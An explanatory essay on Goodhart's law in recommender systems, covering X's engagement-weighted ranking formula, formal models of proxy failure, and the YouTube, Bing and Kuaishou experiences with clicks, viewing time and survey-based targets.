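# Goodhart's law in recommender systems: engagement targets and survey-based wellbeing targets

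## What does a recommender maximise, and what is Goodhart's law?

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, from a large stock and puts them in order for a particular person. Social media feeds, video home pages and online shops all use them. Designers would like the order to reflect what each person values, but nobody can observe that directly. They instead use a proxy, which is a measurable quantity, such as clicks or viewing time, that usually correlates with what they care about. When someone instructs a system, a team or a company to raise a proxy, the proxy becomes a target. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

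It helps to know exactly what a feed maximises before asking whether Goodhart's law holds for feeds, though this target is less obvious than it sounds.

### How a feed gets its order

Outsiders can inspect the ranking on X, formerly Twitter, more closely than on any other platform. With its 2023 code release, X became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A new release in January 2026 left out the weights, the numbers that matter most, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* pointed out. X published the weights in August 2026. It has kept private the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

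When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere on the platform, as Social Media Today described. A model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, block its author, report it, and so on. There are about sixty such predictions per post by the count in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code made with the help of AI. Finally a value formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

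score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that a user will take a particular action on a post, though a few are predicted amounts, such as seconds of viewing. Each w is the weight for that action. The model learns the probabilities from data, and staff can edit the weights in a configuration file. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), listed the main weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link and −234 for a report.

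Take three invented posts and one invented reader, with X's weights for likes, replies and copied links.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a copied link | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Jibe about cyclists | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

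With a reply weight of 5, the photo ranks first and the jibe last. Raising that weight to 20 moves the jibe to the top, although the posts and the reader are unchanged. A weight of 20 is realistic, because X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts between people who follow each other, according to JOPR. Negative weights lower a post's score. If the model also predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance of the jibe being reported, the jibe's score would fall by 0.234 to about 0.29, below the photo's.

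The weights in the August code multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of likes or reports already received, so one report does not cancel 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), as many readers concluded. Antipov reported that X's developers added a note saying this and explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On those figures, predicted reports lower the average post's score by less than half of what predicted likes add. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to how much the designers care about an action, because some of it only makes up for the action's rarity.

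X also adjusts the results after computing the weighted sum. It marks down repeated posts by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75 and reshuffles the result for variety. Other platforms work in much the same way. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, described the core of a typical ranking system as a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

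### What a platform can measure, and at which level it aims

That paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and much of what it reports is based on their accounts. Its vocabulary is still useful. It sorts the measures platforms use into six kinds.

| Measure | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user actively chooses to come back | Daily active users, sessions |
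| Engagement | What a user does with an item | Click, like, comment, share, viewing time |
| Quality score | A rating of an item that is the same for every viewer | Spam score, informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | An answer about one item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | An answer about the person's overall experience or attitudes | Satisfaction with the app, wellbeing |
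| User control | A setting or command that shapes what the feed shows later | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

The boundary between engagement and controls is partly a matter of convention. Cunningham and colleagues count a like as engagement, although the button looks like a control, because other people can see a like and it does not directly set what appears next. They count reporting a post as a control, even though a report may not change the reporter's own feed. Item-level surveys usually go to a random sample of users and impressions, whereas a small, active minority of users produces much of the engagement and most of the use of controls.

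The same paper also distinguishes four levels of objective, which describe how a company uses a measure.

The top-level objective is the company goal, a total that the whole firm or a large team tries to raise, such as daily active users or revenue. The next is the holdout goal, which measures a team's changes over six to twelve months. A random group of users, the holdout, stays on the old system during that time, and the team's result is the difference between the holdout and the other users. The third is the launch test, which typically runs for one or two weeks and helps decide whether to release a single change, often based on clicks or impressions. The lowest-level objective is the value formula, a sum of predictions about one user and one item.

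The sentence "the platform maximises engagement" is therefore close to literally true of most value formulas, but it may be false of the company. Its managers might gladly accept fewer clicks if more users returned, and they put clicks in the formula only because they expect clicks to bring people back. That expectation is shaky. Platforms would like to know which weights maximise long-term retention, but the workshop's participants reached no consensus on how to find out. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Existing usage data are more plentiful, but keen users differ from casual ones in ways that are hard to correct for.

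The same change can even look good at one level and bad at another. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, and the largest differences came from switching off the terms against clickbait and against pages full of advertising. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most measures, with around 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Facebook would therefore have had reason to drop the quality terms if it had relied on a launch test instead of a long enough holdout.

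Each level is thus a proxy for the one above it, and the company goal is at best a proxy for what users value. Any of these proxies can diverge from what it stands for.

### Goodhart, Campbell and the popular version

Goodhart's law began as an observation about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially those involving the measures chosen as targets. This history comes from a first-person account by Goodhart, which an anonymous blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart (1984) reprinted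 the paper in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

The same account calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. It generalises from cases and does not specify how bad the collapse will be. Formal models suggest that the severity varies a great deal. Using a simple model, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that the damage depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong.

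The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate their programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the mid-1970s. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, he argued, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. Goodhart's remark doesn't mention this distortion of the activity. Campbell's clearest example was a schools experiment in Texarkana that paid teaching firms according to their pupils' gains on a test. The firms taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. He also thought that if officials judged local services by opinion surveys, political organisations would campaign to get residents to answer in a particular way.

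The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than Goodhart's because it drops his "tend to". Read literally, it would rule out any useful target, which few people believe. The weaker claim, that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target, is the one worth testing on feeds.

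### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in 2018, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Regressional Goodhart requires only that the proxy be imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidate is seldom the best, even though tall players are better on average. Similarly, suppose people linger on posts that interest them and also on posts with tiny print. A feed ranked by viewing time will then fill its top places with interesting posts and a disproportionate number of posts with tiny print. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest variant to correct, because a designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount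 high scores accordingly.

Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, past data from ordinary posts may be a poor guide to the most widely shared ones. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, used a survey that asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two percent, were less likely than average to be rated good and more likely to be rated bad. This is consistent with extremal Goodhart but doesn't prove it, because the comparison is only with the average post, and ratings might worsen as reach increases across the whole range.

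In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated because something else causes both, so raising the proxy directly doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length yields long answers that are no better. Similarly, people who write long comments on a feed may come back more often because keen users do both. If so, a platform that coaxes casual users into writing long comments would get the comments but no extra visits.

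In adversarial Goodhart, other people with aims of their own try to game the chosen proxy (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). Facebook found in 2019 that non-American administrators, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement.

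Only this last mechanism requires anyone to behave badly. A platform with honest creators and well-meaning engineers would still run into the other three.

All four leave room for substitution, which means raising a measured score by a route that does not raise what the score stands for. A team told to increase daily active users can do so by improving the feed or by sending more notifications. A target's resistance to substitution is how difficult substitution is, and it depends on who or what is optimising for the target. A ranking model can only reorder posts, while a creator can change the posts themselves and a product team can change almost anything, including the wording of a survey. A team could move its average survey score a long way by asking a different question about the same feed. Several participants in the 2024 workshop said that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5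 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar.

### Satisfied with what?

Proposals to rank by "satisfaction" or "wellbeing" conflate several things that a survey can measure. Satisfaction with an item is a judgement of one post or video, and satisfaction with a platform is a judgement of the whole service. Momentary mood is how a person feels right now, and life satisfaction is how they rate their life overall. Someone who spends an evening reading about a flood in their home town may find every article worth the time, think well of the app, feel miserable, and rate their life the same as they did the week before.

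These quantities also respond differently to changes in ranking. Platforms can often change how people report specific experiences, such as the severity of bullying, but satisfaction with the platform is harder to move. When Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, a holdout comparison showed 0.5% more people choosing the highest level of satisfaction. Other internal analyses of the same change found effects that were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people with a six-month holdout found no difference in general wellbeing. Across the studies that Cunningham and colleagues collected, ranking typically changed broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. That is less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 2.

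A measure that moves so little is nearly useless in a two-week launch test, even if it is a good company goal. These small changes don't show that feeds have no effect on people's lives. Most of these experiments change the feed for individual users and compare their answers, so they miss indirect effects, such as publishers changing what they produce to suit the ranking.

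## Why does maximising a proxy separate it from what it measures?

Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms describe how a proxy can fail but not how much damage each failure does. To quantify the damage, researchers have built simple mathematical models in which they know both the score and the true value behind it. In some models, maximising the proxy produces a smaller gain than the score suggested, while in others it leaves people no better off than chance would, or worse off than before. These results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about where the error comes from, and one can ask whether those assumptions hold for feeds and surveys.

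### Ordinary noise

Suppose every post has a true value to the reader and a score. Both follow a bell curve (they are jointly normal, in the technical phrase), and both are expressed in standard deviations from the average. Let r be the correlation between them. For a post whose score is z standard deviations above average,

expected true value = r × z

With r = 0.5, a post that scores 3 standard deviations above average has an expected true value 1.5 standard deviations above average. A designer who took the score at face value would expect twice that, but the post is still probably much better than average, with only about a 4% chance of being worse. If the noise is unrelated to value, a correlation of 0.5 means that the noise has three times the variance of the value, so on average three quarters of the winning post's excess score is noise.

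Selection weakens the correlation between a proxy and the value it measures. Among posts scoring more than 3 standard deviations above average, the correlation drops from 0.5 to about 0.15, because these posts barely differ in score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that this correlation falls to zero as the cut-off rises, while the expected value of the selected items grows without limit. They call this case "benign". Strathern's wording fits it rather well, since the measure no longer distinguishes good items from very good ones, but a designer would have no reason to abandon the measure.

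Their proof also allows the noise to be related to value. The formula still holds, and selection still helps as long as r is positive. r can be negative only if the error varies more than the value and has a strong negative correlation with it. Maximising the score would then do harm from the first step, but a modest sample of honest ratings would reveal this beforehand.

All of this applies equally to a survey target. A survey answer is a noisy reading of what someone thinks. Users also rate only a tiny fraction of what they see, so a model has to predict the remaining answers, which adds more error. In this world, a platform that switches from clicks to predicted survey answers gains only if r is higher even with those prediction errors.

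The weak point is the assumption that the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, which makes enormous errors so rare that they hardly matter. A feed that picks a few dozen posts out of thousands selects only the highest scores, where enormous errors might matter if they are more common than a bell curve implies.

### Rare but enormous errors

In a hypothetical set of posts, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each post's score equals its true value, except that one post in a thousand, chosen at random, has its score inflated by between 5 and 500, as can happen when a viewer falls asleep with a video playing. The top 1% of posts by score have an average true value of about 0.95. The top 0.1% are all inflated posts, and their average true value is 0.5, the same as for posts picked at random.

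*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives the general version. The true value again lies between 0 and 1, but the error follows a power law, so large errors are rare but never negligible. As the cut-off rises, the average value of the selected items first climbs, then drops sharply and returns to the average for the whole stock. As it falls, the correlation between score and value among selected items turns negative. A poor item needs a larger error than a good one to reach the cut-off, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. The worst of the selected items therefore tend to have the highest scores.

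The paper derives a rough limit on how selective one can safely be in this setting. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and value, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows thirty posts out of three thousand candidates selects the top 1%, and no engagement measure correlates nearly that closely with what users value.

It is not obvious that these assumptions hold for feeds. If true value has the heavier tail, because a few posts are worth far more than the rest, the same paper shows that the correlation among top items approaches 1 and hard selection is safe. Which tail is heavier is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of tails in real applications as future work.

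The independence of error and value is also doubtful. A headline that withholds the key fact attracts clicks for that reason, so the same omission makes it worse and inflates its score. When error depends on value, selecting for a high score can lower value as well as cancel any gains. *On Goodhart's law* constructs a case in which worse items have heavier-tailed errors. Maximising the score then drives the expected value down without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of value. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low values, and the value of the selected items falls towards the lowest possible level. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so ruling out extreme errors isn't enough to show that a proxy is safe. The errors in all these examples arise by accident, but creators who study the target can produce them on purpose.

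A survey target is partly protected from extreme errors. No answer on a five-point scale can be wrong by more than four points, so a few bad answers can't outweigh the rest. Platforms can get much the same protection more easily by capping the viewing time that counts for any one video.

A survey scale limits the answer but not the error. If someone gives 5 out of 5 to an investment video and then loses their savings by following it, the gap between the score and the true value is as large as the loss. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* makes the general point that when the measure has no long tail, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the goal, though it calls this somewhat speculative.

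The paper also includes a simulation that bears directly on surveys, because its recommender relies on what the user says. In each of 100 rounds, the recommender shows an item, represented by a single number, and the user says whether they would have liked a higher or lower one. The recommender then moves in that direction, in steps that shrink over time. But the user's answers reflect a mix of their original taste and everything they have seen so far.

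The experiment drew 100,000 step sizes and gave each one two scores. In the test score, the user's original taste weighed as much as fifty items already viewed. In the true score, it weighed only as much as five, so the user's taste drifted far more easily than in the test. Although the two scores had a correlation of 0.8, the step size with the best test score had a true score of only 986, when 56,539 was achievable.

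Much of the size of that collapse comes from the scoring rule. A round scores 100,000 points if the item exactly matches the user's current taste, and about 100 if it misses by 0.1. The best recommender scored less over all 100 rounds than it would have for one exact match, so huge gaps between recommenders were almost guaranteed. The paper does not present the simulation as compelling evidence. But the feedback loop does carry over to real surveys. The recommender had helped to shape the user's answers, so asking the user did not remove the recommender's influence.

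### What the target leaves out

A target can do damage even if it contains no measurement error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) illustrate this with a content feed whose designers care equally about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall value is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, they require the squares of the attributes to add up to no more than 100. The highest possible overall value is therefore 20, with each attribute at 5.

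Diversity and community wellbeing are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. The table tracks an invented feed that starts high in diversity and wellbeing but low in revenue and engagement quality, as a chronological feed might.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Target score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
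| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

During the first half of the optimisation, every increase in the target makes things better. By the last step, the system is losing 2.8 points each of diversity and wellbeing to gain 1.1 points on the target. The target score alone does not indicate where the turning point is.

Whether 14.1 counts as harm depends on the starting point. This feed fell from 16, but a poorly run feed that began with 1, 1, 5 and 5, a total of 12, would have improved despite the lopsided target.

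Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. If the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the target ends at its lowest possible level, because the system can trade whatever remains of it for something the target rewards. The second, stronger result is that overall value can fall below any given level, provided that very lopsided states are either impossible or undesirable and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

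They describe their feed example as meeting the theorem's conditions, but the formula they print doesn't quite meet them. The theorem requires that lowering an attribute always frees up room for the others. The formula squares each attribute, so lowering one below zero takes up room instead. The system would therefore leave diversity and wellbeing at zero, and overall value would end at 14.1. They also give no lower bounds for the four attributes, and if some rule kept diversity and wellbeing at 3 or above, the same narrow target would end at an overall value of 18.8. The example supports a limited loss, and anyone who claims an unlimited one for a real feed has to name what can get worse without limit.

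Another assumption is that the system has already made every improvement that doesn't worsen any attribute. A platform that removes spam may raise all four attributes at once. Trade-offs arise only when such improvements have run out, which is more likely at a company that has tuned its feed for years.

This model applies fully to surveys, because every survey question leaves something out. Asking viewers whether a video was worth their time, for example, doesn't measure its effect on anyone else. In the four-attribute example, adding a perfect measure of community wellbeing to the target raises the final value from 14.1 to 17.3, with diversity still at zero. Replacing the whole target with that measure would lower the final value to 10. The example gives all four attributes equal weight, and someone who values wellbeing far more than revenue would rank the targets differently. Still, it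 is a reason to be wary of replacing one narrow target with another, even if the new one sounds better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the target repeatedly so that it always contains the attributes for which a small increase would do the most good. In the example, these are the scarcest attributes, so revenue and engagement quality were the right target only until the halfway point. But to know when to switch, the designers would need at least a rough measurement of the attributes they had left out for being hard to measure.

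### Users at odds with themselves

The models so far treat a user's true value as a single quantity that the platform measures badly. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) locate the problem in the user. They imagine a platform that aims only to make people happy, not to profit, but judges happiness by behaviour. They compare it to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

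Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view counts as what the user really wants. After an item that appeals to impulse, which happens with probability p, the user moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. An item is worth v on average while the interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. For a user who opens the app at all, this gives

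average items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the q term covers the part of the session the user wants, and the p term covers the part in which only impulse keeps them there. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Here are three feeds with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
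|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0 |

Sessions double in length in both of the altered feeds, but one change has doubled the value of a visit and the other has eliminated it. The platform can't tell the two changes apart from session lengths alone. If it makes the third feed any more moreish, the reflective self expects a visit not to be worthwhile and stops opening the app. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then drops to zero, much as some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

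If moreish items are also more enjoyable on reflection, net value can rise with engagement for a while before it falls. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed differs from the most valuable one, it is because the engaging feed either is more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. A string of long instructional videos, where one short video would have been enough, is an example of the second and doesn't depend on impulse.

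It follows that engagement is a good target when little of the content is moreish and all items have roughly the same value. Their theorem limits how much the user can lose under these conditions. Suppose impulse takes over after at most 5% of items, every item's average value lies within 0.1 of 2, and the best possible feed gives sessions of four items with a net value of roughly 4. Maximising engagement then reduces that net value by at most about 0.9. Most of this possible loss comes from the small differences in value per item, and it grows with session length. A specialised service, such as a library of lectures of similar quality, might satisfy these conditions, but a general feed that mixes friends' news, jokes and quarrels probably doesn't.

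Some of the model's assumptions may understate the harm to users, and one may overstate it. The reflective self correctly forecasts the average value of a visit, so nobody in the model keeps using an app that is bad for them on balance. Real users may keep using such an app because they misjudge its value or because their friends are there. The model also leaves out habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues say may play a major role in overconsumption. However, the model assumes that the reflective self is right, which may overstate the harm. A person who planned to watch a lecture but happily spent the evening watching cat videos may have been wrong to prefer the lecture.

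Even a noisy survey measure of net value would distinguish the second feed in the table from the third. But Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys mainly for diagnosis, because platforms have orders of magnitude fewer survey answers than records of behaviour. A platform could check whether changes that raise engagement tend to lower survey scores, and trust engagement less where they do. It could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In the model, this comparison gives a direct estimate of moreishness.

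They warn against turning that second measure into a target. A user who never opens the app has no unwanted time, so a team told to reduce regret could succeed by driving people away. Someone interrupted mid-scroll by a survey question may well answer on impulse, in which case the answer would have the same flaw as a click.

### Popular filler and rare favourites

Even a user with no inner conflict can end up worse off, because a click on a lifelong favourite counts the same as a click on something passable. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, modelled a platform that shows two items at each visit. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a lot to a small share of users and −1 to the rest, so that their average value is zero, the same as leaving the app. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. The model adds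 some random variation in taste, and the user picks whichever option is best at that moment, including neither item.

When fans of a niche item are rare enough, a platform gets the most engagement by never showing the item to anyone, so it never learns who the fans are. Ordinary users pick something on about 85% of visits if both items are popular, and on about 76% if one of them is niche. A fan who found the niche item would pick it almost every time, but that adds only about 15 percentage points for very few people.

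Besbes and colleagues compared this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind and returns to popular items once the user's choices suggest that they are not a fan. One refusal is normally enough, since a fan would hardly ever pass up the niche item. If the platform counts only the current visit, the policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises average value by 29.3%. If it gives each future visit 99% of the weight of the one before, engagement falls by only 0.12% and average value rises by 53.4%.

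These percentages hold in the limit where fans are extremely rare, and they are averages over users who gain very unequally. If 1% of users are fans, they get nearly all of the gain, while the other 99% briefly put up with a wasted slot. Someone who doubts that enormous benefits to a few people can be added up in this way will give less weight to the 53%. The most extreme result also assumes that the platform knows in advance how values are distributed. Besbes and colleagues dropped that assumption in simulations with other distributions and found a similar pattern when few users liked the niche items. Their model has only one kind of niche, and its users never get bored or change their tastes.

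The result also qualifies the reassuring conclusion that *On Goodhart's law* reaches for cases where true value has the heavier tail. That conclusion requires a score that keeps rising with the value, however high the value goes. Clicks and five-point ratings don't do this. A viewer who found a video mildly pleasant and one who discovered a lifelong hobby through it can both give it a 5. Since most answers on such scales are already 4 or 5, a satisfaction target would favour safe, popular items for much the same reason as a click target. A question that better separates highly valued videos, such as which of the month's videos a person would least like to have missed, might identify their favourites, but only among the videos the feed had shown them.

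## What happened when platforms maximised clicks and viewing time?

On a real platform, unlike in a model, nobody knows the true value that a score is meant to measure. The clearest evidence therefore comes from cases where a score went up while the service obviously got worse. YouTube has described one such case, and Microsoft has described another at its search engine, Bing.

### When frustration counts as success

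In 2011 YouTube launched a machine-learning system that chose recommendations to maximise the number of views. Views rose sharply. But Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director for search and recommendations, told Tandon of Businessworld magazine that his team then examined individual visits and found that some with more views seemed to be the worst for the viewer.

In one case, a person searched for a boxing match and clicked on a video whose thumbnail, the still picture that advertises it, promised footage of the fight. The video showed someone talking about the fight. The viewer gave up within a minute and clicked on four videos in all before reaching the match. Clicks on disappointing videos counted as views, so the system had learned to show more videos like them. Some uploaders were gaming the system, but Goodrow told WNYC Studios that YouTube's eventual remedy was not just a reaction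 to them.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by over 30% because people clicked on more adverts, which looked better beside bad results. Bing's executives had long-term goals for its share of all searches and its revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise both measures. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if Bing judged experiments by those goals, it would make its results worse on purpose.

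The paper locates the fault by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so a change to the search engine can affect total queries only through sessions per user and queries per session. A better search engine should increase sessions per user, because satisfied people return, and should usually reduce queries per session, because people find answers sooner. Suppose people normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, and worse results change this to 9.6 sessions with 2.3 queries each. Total queries rise by about 10%, although people are coming back 4% less often.

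Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. This measure is harder to raise by annoying people than a count of queries is. Even reducing queries per session is an awkward target, since the number also falls when people give up. Slow measures also have a drawback. Kohavi and colleagues found that, for several of Bing's key measures, running an experiment for longer did not narrow the uncertainty about the size of the effect.

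### YouTube's move to viewing time

In September 2011, Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to argue that the goal should be viewing time, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a blog essay that retells part of John Doerr's 2018 book *Measure What Matters*. It took him six months to persuade them. YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) that time watched would become the leading indicator, though the system would still use clicks.

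Meyerson explained in *YouTube Now* that, under the new target, YouTube favoured videos that increased a person's total viewing on the site, including whatever they watched next. By that measure, a repair video that solves the viewer's problem and lets them leave the site may score worse than one that leads them to watch three more videos.

Views fell by almost 20% in a day. Goodrow had expected a large drop, but it still alarmed the company. According to a Business Insider interview with him, reposted by VideoNuze, the analytics then showed that as many people were visiting as before and that viewing time was rising significantly. One creator, whose videos Goodrow regarded as misleading, phoned to complain that he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage.

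If a fifth of views can disappear without any loss of visitors, many of those views were probably worth little to anyone. The evidence that retention later rose is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues credit the switch with a long-term increase, but the source they cite, Goodrow's 2021 article *On YouTube's recommendation system*, gives no retention figure. Goodrow told Tandon that the number of daily viewers had grown by 40% year on year since March 2014, but by then two years had passed since the switch, and he also credited a redesigned home page with some of the growth in viewing. Participants in the 2024 workshop on ranking generally found that the length of an engagement is more useful for predicting retention than whether it happened, which is consistent with YouTube's account.

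Later in 2012, YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level then. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of Doerr's book, says the number was largely arbitrary, chosen because it was simple and inspiring. The company reached it in October 2016, helped by about 150 changes that each added roughly 0.2% to viewing. If all those gains lasted and compounded, they would have increased viewing by about 35%.

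YouTube accepted some losses of viewing time for the sake of better videos. But once the goal was in place, its staff "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time", according to *Clippings from Measure What Matters* (2019), a reader's notes on the book. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used company metrics like this one to guide most business and technical decisions, including staff pay and the design of the recommender. Viewing time was thus the company's goal, its test for launching changes and its target for ranking videos. Using one measure for all three makes a company easier to coordinate, but it leaves staff without a separate measure to check viewing time against, in the way that they can check clicks against viewing time.

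Goodrow acknowledged in a 2021 article that "not all watchtime is equal" and gave the example of nights when he stayed up late watching random videos. YouTube has added viewer surveys to its ranking. Fortune reported in 2019 that YouTube was also developing a measure called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work.

Critics make the much more serious charge that the billion-hour goal led YouTube to recommend extremist videos. The blog essay on the goal bases this case mostly on stories from people who said recommendations had drawn them in, but such stories can't show what would have happened under a different target. Goodrow answers that flat-earth videos, for example, get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. That doesn't settle the matter either, because a video with few viewers can still keep some of them watching for hours, and a personalised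 recommender is designed to find those people.

### Why viewing time favours long videos

A five-minute video can collect more viewing time than a twenty-second one even from people who like it less, which engineers call duration bias. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) documented it in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, using data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that then had over 320 million daily users. In a sample of more than 20 billion viewings, people tended to watch longer videos for longer. Over 11 months, while the platform pursued viewing time, the videos it showed shifted progressively towards longer ones. Changes in what people uploaded may account for some of that shift, since the comparison doesn't separate them out.

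Someone equally interested in two videos will spend more time on the longer one, and a good prediction of viewing time should reflect that. But a recommender learns from the videos it has already shown, which often gives it more training data on long videos, and a common training method also gives longer viewings more weight. The model then predicts viewing time less accurately for short videos and may overlook one that suits the user. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, found that prediction models tended to amplify the duration bias already in their data.

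Zhan and colleagues correct for this in four steps:

1. Sort past viewings into equal groups according to the length of the video.
2. Within each group, replace the viewing time with its percentile, so that a viewing at the 80th percentile lasted longer than 80% of viewings of similar videos.
3. Train one model to predict this percentile for any user and video.
4. Convert the predicted percentile back into seconds, using the group's own distribution, and rank by the result.

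The last step matters a great deal. Here are two invented videos.

| Video | Length | Predicted percentile for its length | Predicted viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to tie a bowline | 20 seconds | 80th | 19 seconds |
| Celebrity interview | 5 minutes | 40th | 45 seconds |

The knot video is the better match for this viewer by percentile, but Zhan and colleagues rank by seconds watched, which puts the interview first. Their method makes the estimates for short videos more accurate by stopping data on long videos from distorting them, but the platform's target is still viewing time, so long videos keep the advantage of having more seconds to watch.

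On past data, a model that predicted seconds directly put about 68% of video pairs in the right order by viewing time, compared with about 71% for the new method with thirty groups. With many more groups, accuracy fell again because each group held too little data. In a 24-hour live test with more than 15 million users in each test group, the method raised total viewing time by 0.746%, compared with a typical gain of about 0.1% for changes at Kuaishou. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. Kuaishou adopted the method, but the test did not measure whether viewers were happier with what they saw.

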